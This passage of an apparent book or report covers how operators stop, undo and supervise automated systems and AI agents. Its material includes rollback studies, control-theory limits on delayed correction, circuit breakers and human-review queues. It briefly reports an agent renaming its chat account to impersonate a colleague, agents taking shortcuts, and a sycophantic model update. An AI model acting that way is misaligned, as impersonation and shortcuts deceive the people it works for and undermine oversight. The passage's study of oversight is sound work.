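Stopping a system also stops its useful work. While the payments agent is off, correct invoices go unpaid, and suppliers may charge for the delay. The more services depend on a system, the more reason an operator has to be certain of a fault before stopping it, and the fault does harm while the operator waits.

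Stopping a system can cause harm. A robot arm that loses power may drop its load, a driverless car that stops where it is may block traffic, and a database may be left half converted. Engineers therefore define a safe state in advance, which the system can reach quickly and stay in without doing harm. The robot arm lowers its load before it powers down. The payments agent might send no new orders but keep reading the bank's confirmations, so that its records stay correct.

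Switching automatically to a safe state can also remove the need for someone to decide whether to stop the system. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion. If the program had halted automatically at the limit, Knight could have looked for the cause while the program was off. An automatic halt will sometimes stop a healthy system, so the limit has to balance that error against letting a faulty system keep running.

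### Withdrawn in 78 minutes, repaired over days

On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running Falcon, its software that watches for attacks. It withdrew the file quickly, at 05:27, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. As at Knight, the automation that failed did not use modern AI. The file caused the software to read a value that was not there.

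Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of those that had received it crashed each time they started, often before they could download the correction. Some recovered after repeated restarts, but someone had to start each of the others in a special mode and delete the file, which required a separate recovery key if the disk was encrypted. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing 8.5 million machines this way would take more than two million hours, though the real total was probably lower because some machines did not need it. The company reported on 25 July, six days later, that 97% of its Windows installations were running again.

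CrowdStrike could correct its own servers with one action, but recovery was slow, mainly because the faulty file was already on millions of machines that belonged to other people. Services that depended on those machines added to the delay. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at about $500 million, although CrowdStrike disputes how much of that loss it caused. To prevent a recurrence, CrowdStrike began to give customers more control over when they receive such files and to release the files in stages, which limits how many copies exist when someone recognises a fault.

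### Users who want the old version back

OpenAI faced neither of these obstacles when it withdrew GPT-4o, because the model ran on servers that it controlled. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they preferred the older model's writing and others because they relied on it for company or emotional support. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could keep using it, and OpenAI restored it for them within days.

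OpenAI tried again to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, announcing on 29 January 2026 that the model would leave on 13 February. Users again protested and petitioned, but the company kept to its date, 190 days after the first attempt. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand because free users could no longer choose the model, and at ChatGPT's size even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI did not publish what the delay cost.

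The case shows resistance from users, but it is an imperfect example of a correction because OpenAI presented the first withdrawal as a move to a better model, not as the repair of a fault. However, GPT-4o was the model whose sycophantic update OpenAI had reversed in April 2025, and families have since sued the company over deaths and other harm that they attribute to conversations with the model. A trait that some people consider harmful may be the reason others are attached to a system, so operators who want to remove it can expect objections from the people it affects most.

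A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot later withdraw the model. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the weights of WizardLM-2 and took them down within about a day, after realising they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the files and posted copies elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the first one can keep running, changing and sharing it. Of the four steps, the developer can still fully carry out only prevention, and only for future releases.

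### Undoing an agent's actions

Software engineers developed several ways to undo a computer's work long before language models, and researchers have now adapted them to agents. The simplest is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's state that the operator can restore. It covers only what was saved, so a checkpoint of the payments agent can restore the agent's memory and records but not its suppliers' bank accounts.

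A compensating action offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a payment or a cancellation offsets a booking. In the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987, engineers divide a long operation into steps and give each step a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. This may not fully restore the starting point. A hotel may keep a cancellation fee, for example, and some steps have no compensating action. Somebody also has to choose the right compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM, an earlier system, for relying on a language model to find each tool's compensating action, since the model may invent one that does not work.

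A transaction avoids some of this by holding back effects until the system commits them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a whole agent run as a transaction, which commits only if the run has met the conditions of its task and must otherwise be rolled back or compensated for. *Cordon* (2026) holds messages and other outside effects in a staging area until the system has checked them together.

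*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that sits between an agent and its tools and combines compensation with holding back. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the reservations through at once because it can cancel them later, but it holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. When all calls have finished, Atomix closes the list of effects and waits until no earlier work on the same bookings can still arrive. Then it commits and sends the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

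To test this, they ran 500 trials in which a problem such as a failed tool or outdated information made the email invalid before the task was complete. They counted how often the email was sent anyway.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly marked as reversible | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

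The saga failed so often because no compensating action can unsend an email. Checkpoints failed when the agent repeated its calls after a restore. In a matching set of valid cases, every method delivered all 500 emails, so Atomix did not reach zero failures by blocking everything. Two older techniques also reached zero after the researchers wrote special code for the email tool.

Atomix's advantage was smaller in general fault recovery. On 30 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, where each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, it completed 17 cleanly. Checkpoint and replay completed 16, which is not a statistically significant difference, and the other methods completed at most two.

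These results depend on each tool being marked correctly and every call passing through Atomix. If a task has two irreversible effects and the second fails after the first has gone out, Atomix can only record the partial result. It also doesn't check whether an action is a good idea. If the payments agent orders the wrong amount and no other check catches the error, the transaction commits and the money is sent.

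Holding back an action helps only if the hold lasts longer than it takes to detect the fault. A bank could hold large transfers for a day, which would be long enough to stop an error that the accounts department finds that afternoon. A one-day hold would not help with a fault like the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI took 55 days to recognise. Longer holds catch more faults but make the agent less useful, and few tasks can wait two months.

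Most agent systems appear to have no rollback mechanism. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found rollback mechanisms in only 27 of them.

### When the agent does not know what happened

The payments agent went wrong because it could not tell a failed payment from a successful one whose confirmation was lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) measured how often agents recover from this situation. It ran each task twice in simulated business services, once normally and once with a fault. In the main test, the service carried out the agent's request, but its reply never arrived. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, attempted 12 tasks under several recovery methods, for 2,880 pairs of runs.

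The models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run in a pair succeeded, they recovered from the fault in the other run only 46.7% of the time. When the software repeated the failed call, 53% of all faulted runs produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

A known remedy is the idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that a service that receives the request twice acts on it only once. The keys worked perfectly on the three tasks whose services checked them. Most services in the test did not check them, so the keys reduced the share of runs with duplicates only from 53% to 45%. With so few tasks, the overall gain in recovery was not statistically significant.

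Sah and colleagues then repeated the test with two more capable commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. These recovered 21% of the time with simple retries and 33% of the time with keys that only some services checked. When the researchers made all 12 services check the keys, recovery rose to 97% and duplicates disappeared. An operator often cannot make that change, because the services belong to other companies.

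Keys may also work less well outside the test. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may reword its request when it retries, so a key derived from the original wording may not match.

When the fault occurred mattered as much as the recovery method. If the connection failed before the service had changed anything, simple retries recovered 78% of the time, and they caused no duplicates among pairs whose normal run had succeeded. If the fault occurred halfway through a change, no run recovered, whether the agent used simple retries, keys or a local log. Checking the service before retrying helped in one of the four tasks tested, a cloud deployment. In another task, a leftover lock file blocked all further work, and the agent had no permitted way to clear it.

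A stop order that arrives halfway through a change could leave similar debris, though Sah and colleagues tested failing services, not operators' commands. Their tests also had only one fault per run and used simulated services, which are less busy and more predictable than real ones.

### Faults that survive a restore

To keep an error from recurring, people need to find where it began, which may be long before anyone can see its effects. Wang and colleagues traced the origins of errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, taken from two public collections. A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude read each run in full and, following a written protocol, recorded where the first fault entered, how it spread, whether anyone noticed, and which controls could have caught it.

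The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, most often as a wrong decision or an invented fact. In 72% of runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but agents often responded by changing the next action while keeping the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form.

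According to these annotations, restoring the agent's own state to the point just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, and a restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had already corrupted state that several agents shared. Even in the 35, someone would have had to notice the fault and know when it began, because checkpoints do not detect faults.

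Other controls could have caught the fault in more of the runs. An independent judge who read the evidence that the agents had ignored could have caught it in 74%, a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67%, and checks of the agents' beliefs against their surroundings in 43%. These figures are judgements based on transcripts. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place, and no human has yet checked the annotations systematically. In the runs that already had a human label, Claude's choice of the first fault fell within one step of that label 59% of the time.

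Wang and colleagues also report that no response fully removed the error. However, the collections contain only failed runs, so they leave out any run in which an agent corrected itself and finished the task. The study therefore describes what failed corrections have in common, but not how often corrections fail.

Operators can also fix one error without addressing similar ones. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that error but, according to the SEC, did not broadly consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems or with other causes.

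### What cannot be undone

None of the 95 runs did lasting damage outside its own system, so they offer no evidence on repairing such damage. Wang and colleagues describe a separate run that shows why repair can be difficult. An agent in a simulated software company needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account renamed. An administrator could change the name back, but could not make the recipient forget the message.

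Disclosing a secret is the clearest example of an action that no undo mechanism can reverse. If an agent reveals a password, the owner can change it, but someone may have already used it. There is no similar remedy for a disclosed diagnosis or home address. The operator can ask the recipients to delete the information but cannot verify that every copy is gone.

Other people also act on a system's mistakes before anyone corrects them. In 37 stocks, Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors traded at those prices, and some gained while others lost. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but selling them did not give the other investors the prices they would have had without the error.

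## When feedback arrives too late to stabilise a process

Knight Capital's faulty program lost about $10 million a minute on average, so stopping it in half the time would have saved roughly half the money. Delay matters more when a fault grows. If an error doubles every ten minutes, the last ten minutes before the correction do about as much harm as all the earlier minutes combined. Beyond a certain delay, a correction based on the size of the error cannot bring the error under control.

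Suppose a shop's pricing agent sets a price 1% too high. Rivals' software copies the price and the agent follows the rivals, so the error doubles every ten minutes. The operator pushes the price back at a speed proportional to the error, but knows only how large the error was some minutes ago. In symbols,

x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

where x is the error, x′ is the speed at which it changes, a is the rate at which it grows on its own, and k is the strength of the correction. The delay τ (tau) is the whole response time, from the error to the moment the correction takes effect. For an error that doubles every ten minutes, a is ln 2 divided by 10, or about 0.069 per minute.

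Without a delay, any k larger than a would work. With a delay, the operator reacts to an old error, which was smaller than the present one if the error has been growing. When the error changes slowly, its old value is roughly x − τx′. Putting this into the equation and collecting terms gives

(1 − kτ)·x′ = −(k − a)·x.

The error shrinks only if k is larger than a and kτ is below 1, which requires aτ to be below 1. This derivation is approximate, but Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove the same limit exactly in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*. Once the delay reaches 1/a, no proportional correction can stabilise the process. In the example, 1/a is about 14.4 minutes, during which an uncorrected error grows about 2.7-fold.

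If detection takes ten minutes, the decision three and the price change two, the total delay of 15 minutes is too long for a correction to stabilise the process. With a delay of 13 minutes, a correction can work, but only if its strength, k, is between the growth rate, a, and about 1.16a. An operator who misjudges the growth rate by a fifth could miss that range.

### Why a stronger correction can be worse

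In this model, an operator who corrects harder to make up for being late reduces the maximum delay at which the correction still works. By Kunisch and Rodrigues's formula, that maximum is 10.9 minutes for a correction of strength 1.5a, 8.7 minutes for 2a, and 4.0 minutes for 5a.

The table shows the price error in per cent when the delay is ten minutes, so the first correction arrives at minute 10. Negative numbers mean the price is too low.

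| Strength of correction | Minute 10 | Minute 40 | Minute 70 | Minute 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 1.2a | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2a | 2.0 | −2.8 | 4.0 | −5.6 |

The weaker correction overshoots by about half a percentage point, and then the error fades. The stronger one looks better at first, cutting the error to 1.2% by minute 20. But at minute 30 the price is 1.2% too low, while the operator's latest figure still shows it 1.2% too high. The operator therefore keeps pushing the price down, later overcorrects in the other direction, and makes each swing larger than the last.

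### How much information the operator needs

Even a prompt correction needs information about the error. Suppose the operator knows that the error lies in a range two percentage points wide, and that this range doubles every ten minutes. After ten minutes it is four points wide. One yes-or-no answer, or one bit, such as whether the error is above or below the middle of the range, brings it back to two points. One bit every ten minutes therefore only just stops the uncertainty from growing, and the operator needs slightly more than that to stay in control.

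This is an instance of the data-rate theorem, which requires feedback to carry more than a/ln 2 bits per unit of time. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) recounts how Tatikonda and Mitter extended the theorem from one variable to many. Nair and Evans then showed that it also holds when random disturbances have no upper limit, if the aim is to keep the average squared deviation bounded. The scheme in *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) achieves the minimum rate in the long run for the simplest case, a single variable without disturbances.

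One bit every ten minutes is tiny next to the 50 petabytes of agent records that OpenAI had to search, but that bit has to be about the right variable. As with the train's speed sensor, millions of bits a second don't help if none of them show how far the price has drifted. If several errors grow independently, the required rates add up. Each error also needs its own reliable stream of information, according to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*.

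How well a person can balance a stick on their palm depends partly on where they look. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) calculates how much the person's errors of perception are amplified into movements of the stick. The amplification is lowest when the person watches a point high enough on the stick. If they look lower, the stick can appear still while it is moving, and the unavoidable amplification rises even though their eyes deliver as much information as before.

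### What prediction can and cannot do

An operator with a good model of the process can estimate the current error from an old report. If the error doubles in ten minutes and a ten-minute-old report shows 2%, the operator can double that figure, subtract the effect of corrections already on their way, and act on the result. Kunisch and Rodrigues use such a predictor to overcome delay. With an exact model, the method is not limited to delays shorter than 1/a. *Rapid stabilizability of infinite-dimensional control systems with time delays* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of systems, the length of the delay does not affect whether feedback that uses past history can stabilise them.

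A small mistake in the model causes a larger mistake in the prediction as the delay grows. Suppose the operator's model has the error doubling every ten minutes, but it actually doubles every nine. Over a ten-minute delay, the operator underestimates its growth by about 7%. Over an hour, the operator expects the error to grow 64-fold, but it grows about 102-fold.

Leong and Doyle show that every controller also amplifies measurement noise, in the worst case by a factor of at least e^(aτ). For the pricing agent, this factor is 2 with a delay of ten minutes, 8 with half an hour and 64 with an hour. The inverse of this factor also limits the relative model error that a linear controller can be guaranteed to withstand, by a standard result in robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with inaccurate models. The limit is 50% at ten minutes, 12.5% at half an hour and under 2% at an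 hour.

Karafyllis and Krstic (2012), in *Robust Predictor Feedback for Discrete-Time Systems with Input Delays*, give an example of a system that changes in steps, where the model misjudges how much a deviation grows at each step. With a delay of r steps, their basic predictor works only if this error is less than 1/(r + 1) of the deviation per step. The limit is 50% when the delay is one step and 10% when it is nine. They also develop a revised controller to reduce this sensitivity to model error.

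A predictor also needs an accurate value for the delay. *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019) notes that most designs assume the delay is known exactly. In an example from *Delay-Robustness of Linear Predictor Feedback Without Restriction on Delay Rate* (2012), a predictor built for a delay of one unit works only while the true delay stays within a band around one. This is hard to guarantee when part of the delay is the time until somebody reads an alert, which may be two minutes at noon and eight hours at night.

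### How strongly to correct under uncertainty

Operators are often unsure how much effect a correction will have. In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed that this kind of uncertainty can justify a weaker correction. Suppose one unit of correction removes one unit of error on average, but the effect varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the operator corrects a fraction f of the error, the average squared error that remains, as a share of the original squared error, is

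(1 − f)² + 0.25f².

The first term comes from correcting too little on average, and the second from the correction's unpredictable effect. A full correction (f = 1) leaves 0.25, while the best choice, f = 0.8, leaves 0.20. Squaring matters because it makes one large miss worse than several small ones.

Brainard's calculation is about uncertainty in the effect of an action. The Banque de France points out in an article on his principle that it does not imply that a central bank should act weakly merely because the bank is unsure of the state of the economy. Reinhart (2003) notes in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World* that many later studies found exceptions to the principle.

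Some of these exceptions concern how a problem develops after a weak response. The Banque de France cites Söderström (2002), who found that a central bank should respond more aggressively when it is unsure how long inflation shocks will last. Giannoni (2002) ranked policies by their worst outcomes, as robust control does, and found that aggressive action had the least bad worst outcome. Dupraz and colleagues (2023) added that if firms expect a weak response, they also expect higher inflation and raise their prices, which makes inflation worse.

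When a fault is growing, the operator can correct too little as well as too much. Suppose the error doubles between corrections, each correction acts at once, and its effect varies independently with the same standard deviation of 0.5. Doubling the error multiplies its square by 4, and a correction with f = 0.8 multiplies the average squared error by 0.20. Together they multiply it by 0.8, so it shrinks from one correction to the next. Correcting either 60% or all of the error keeps the average squared error constant, and correcting less than 60% lets it grow. If the standard deviation were above about 0.58, the average squared error would grow whatever fraction the operator chose. The operator would then have to slow the error's growth or learn more about what the correction does.

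### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and recovered within minutes. The main stock indices, already down more than 4% since the previous day, dropped a further 5–6%, according to a joint report by the CFTC, which regulates futures, and the SEC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account of how the crash unfolded.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster as volume rose. But high volume did not mean that many investors wanted to buy, because much of it came from high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, trading with each other. The program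 received new volume data every minute but ignored price, which mattered most.

By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28, fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained in the market, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising.

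The pause applied only to the E-mini, so many individual shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling after 2:45, partly because earlier falls had triggered stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal, and the exchanges cancelled the extreme trades.

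The crash partly fits the model. Falling prices caused more selling, which lowered prices further, and the fall was too fast for people to correct by hand. The published sequence does not include a growth rate, but if the excess of sell orders had doubled every minute, the longest workable delay would have been about 87 seconds. The individual shares fit less well, since most recovered without a comparable market-wide pause. Their prices stopped falling when buyers returned, which the simple equation does not allow for.

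Researchers also disagree about the fund's part in the crash. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data firm Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders to sell immediately at the best available price. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the fund's trades and found that about half of its orders were of this kind. By FOW's figures, the fund accounted for less than half of long-term investors' net sales of roughly 80,000 contracts over the same 13 minutes.

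### What circuit breakers change

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after a large price move. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades, so one sale could not trigger the next. In the model, this brings *a* close to zero during the pause. The traders' delay τ stays the same, but part of it passes while the error is barely growing. The halt is automatic, so nobody has to notice the fall or decide to stop trading before it begins.

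How long the pause should last depends on what people need to do during it. Five seconds gave computers time to place new orders but would be far too short for a person to investigate. An advisory committee to the two regulators concluded that the pause worked well on 6 May but could be too short if major news moved the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNN Money, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Regulators later replaced these with price bands, known as limit up–limit down, which block trades outside a set range around the recent price. The bands restrain large moves without stopping all trading in the share, though trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the range.

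The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, but the fall on 6 May 2010 was too small to trigger them. Their thresholds have been lower since 2013. For most of the day, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops all US share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

Circuit breakers can also make a fall worse. Traders who expect a halt may sell early, while they still can, which pushes the price towards the threshold. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a theoretical model how this "magnet effect" could raise volatility. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a closure for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 and 7 January the market reached the first threshold, reopened, and reached the second within minutes. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. These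 events are consistent with the magnet effect, but they do not show how far the market would have fallen without the rule.

The American evidence for trading halts is more favourable. The 7% threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, and an industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices never reached the 13% threshold while a second halt could still be triggered. Design may partly explain the difference, since China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart and left little room to trade after the first halt.

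A halt in one place can also move the problem elsewhere. During the 2010 crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares with large price moves, while other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' preliminary hypothesis that this mismatch made the crash worse. A limit on one agent could fail similarly if the agent's work passes to another agent without the limit.

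### Where the model does not apply

Agents are not linear systems. A pricing error cannot double forever, because customers stop buying, and activity that spreads among agents, as the attack on Hugging Face did in July 2026, slows when few agents are left to join. A nonlinear system may behave much like the simple equation near its normal state, but *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that keeping such a system near a chosen point and returning it there from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. An agent that normally responds to small corrections may therefore respond differently after a large failure.

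The delay also varies, because a fault produces stronger evidence as it grows, which shortens the time needed to gather enough evidence for an alarm. Operators also have options other than a proportional correction. If the pricing agent's operator can freeze the price, the 14.4-minute limit does not apply to the freeze. A freeze after 30 minutes would still stop the error at eight times its original size, though the operator would then have to repair the damage.

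Many faults do not grow. If a billing agent overcharges ten customers an hour, a correction after two days stops the overcharging as well as one after two hours, but 480 customers need refunds instead of 20. The model also does not cover a single irreversible act, such as publishing a password.

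## How many agents people can supervise

When a correction needs a human decision, the response time includes the wait until somebody is free. The length of that wait depends on how often agents ask for help, how long each answer takes and how many people are on duty.

### The wait for an answer

Suppose agents send 80 requests for approval an hour, and the staff can answer 100. The simplest model of such a queue, called M/M/1, treats the staff as one reviewer who takes requests in order. The two Ms stand for "memoryless", meaning that requests arrive at random, independently of each other, and that the time each one takes also varies at random. If λ is the number of requests an hour and μ the number the staff can answer, the average time from request to answer, in hours, is

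W = 1/(μ − λ).

At 80 requests an hour this is a twentieth of an hour, or three minutes. The wait then rises much faster than the load.

| Requests an hour | Average time to an answer, one reviewer | The same, five slower reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| 99 | 60 minutes | 61.5 minutes |
| 120 | grows without end | grows without end |

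Queues form even when staff can keep up on average, because nobody can save idle time for later. A reviewer who had nothing to do at ten o'clock is no faster when six requests arrive together at half past. Near full load, reviewers have hardly any spare time to clear such clusters. If 120 requests arrive each hour and staff can handle only 100, the backlog grows by 20 an hour and reaches 160 by the end of an eight-hour shift.

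The last column replaces the single reviewer with five people who each need three minutes per request, so together they can still answer 100 an hour. This makes little difference near capacity. All the figures are long-run averages, and at 99 requests an hour a queue that starts empty takes hundreds of hours to get close to its average. Waits during a single shift would usually be shorter.

The same reasoning gives a rough limit on the number of agents per person. If reviewers should be busy at most 80% of the time, each has 48 minutes an hour for requests. An agent that makes six requests an hour, at three minutes each, uses 18 of those minutes, so one person can supervise two or three such agents. If each agent makes only one request every five hours, one person can supervise 80. This limit counts only the requests that agents make, not the cases where an agent should have asked and didn't.

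### When every car asks at once

A thousand agents that each send one request every 12.5 hours, independently of one another, also produce 80 requests an hour, and the hourly total rarely goes far above 100. But agents that run the same software can all run into the same problem at once. Suppose 100 extra requests arrive at noon. The staff can answer only 20 more requests an hour than usually arrive, so the backlog takes five hours to clear, and a request that arrives just after noon waits about an hour. Averaged over the day, the load is only 84 requests an hour, for which the model predicts a wait of under four minutes, so a staffing plan based on that average would seem adequate despite the long waits after noon.

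On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, as Fortune reported. Traffic signals went dark across the city, where Waymo ran about 1,000 robotaxis according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage led to so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and their late answers added to the congestion.

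The cars coped at first, but Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors that the checks increasingly overloaded remote staff as the blackout continued into the evening (The Voice of San Francisco). Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it Sunday afternoon. City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes and said people had to move more than 60 cars by hand (ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to a summary of the hearing by the county transportation authority (SFCTA). City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

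Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the event was an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said that the software did not seem to have failed, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. An early suspension would have reduced new requests for help while the backlog was still small.

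In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests other possible causes. The outage may have cut the cars' wireless links, or the cars may have rejected the advice they received. Poor sorting of requests could also have made delays spiral beyond what a shortage of staff would explain. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Smith also says that a car arguably deserves a lower rating for autonomy if, while it waits, it simply stops in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

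Waymo has since disclosed that, as of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars (*Advice, not control*, 2026). That is about 43 cars per person, although some cars are always parked. The staff answer requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously. How often the cars send requests remains unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to Waymo and six other companies, says that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

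A rough calculation suggests that the timing of the requests mattered more than their number. Even if all 7,000 crossings had led to requests within five hours, each of 70 staff would have received an average of one every three minutes. They might have managed that if the requests had come evenly. The calculation uses a staffing figure from two months later and leaves out requests from other cities and from cars that never got across, so it can't rule out a shortage of staff.

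Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It began sending all its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and it promised better emergency procedures. The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when the service was small. Relaxing them shortens the queue but also removes a human check. The effect on safety depends on how often staff had stopped a car from making a mistake, and Waymo's account does not include that figure.

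### How people supervise software agents

A queueing model counts a request as finished once someone answers it, even if the answer is wrong. The Senate report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. For software agents, there is more evidence on what reviewers do and how much they catch.

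Many companies limit how far an agent can go alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Among the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent runs at most ten steps before a human intervenes. In 20 separate interviews, teams said they had accepted less capable agents in exchange for more control. Participants were recruited mainly through conferences, an online course and the researchers' own networks. Data collection ended in November 2025, so the limits may have loosened since. 66% of systems could take minutes or longer to respond, so a short wait for approval matters much less for them than for a car in a junction.

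In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct because it had passed its tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all used agents regularly, so the study shows which practices exist but not how common they are.

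*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. Staff did not watch the agents work but examined their outputs and logs afterwards, and sometimes found that an agent had reached its result by a shortcut or with misaligned data. Passi and Singh conclude that supervisors need to know what the system can do, see its actions, control its behaviour and have the chance to intervene in time. Employers therefore have to give reviewers time, training and authority, because a pause button is of little use to reviewers who can't tell when to intervene. The report is qualitative and does not measure how many errors reviewers miss.

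*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small experiments with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and shows the user a record of its steps. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology firm each supervised three tasks at once. The person and the agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, not counting runs that hit time limits or technical errors. The hardest task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

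Twelve participants then tried three ways of summarising an agent's work. They found the most errors with a design that listed the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The researchers built a new interface from these results and tested it on another 12 people, who found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster. Their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than users of the old interface. A better display could shorten the queue without making the answers more reliable. But with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

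Reviewers also need to check fewer cases if the agent's errors are easy to pick out. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a review policy then decided which cases went to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. That is 96 fewer reviews per 1,000 audits for Sonnet 5, although the two systems were almost equally accurate on their own.

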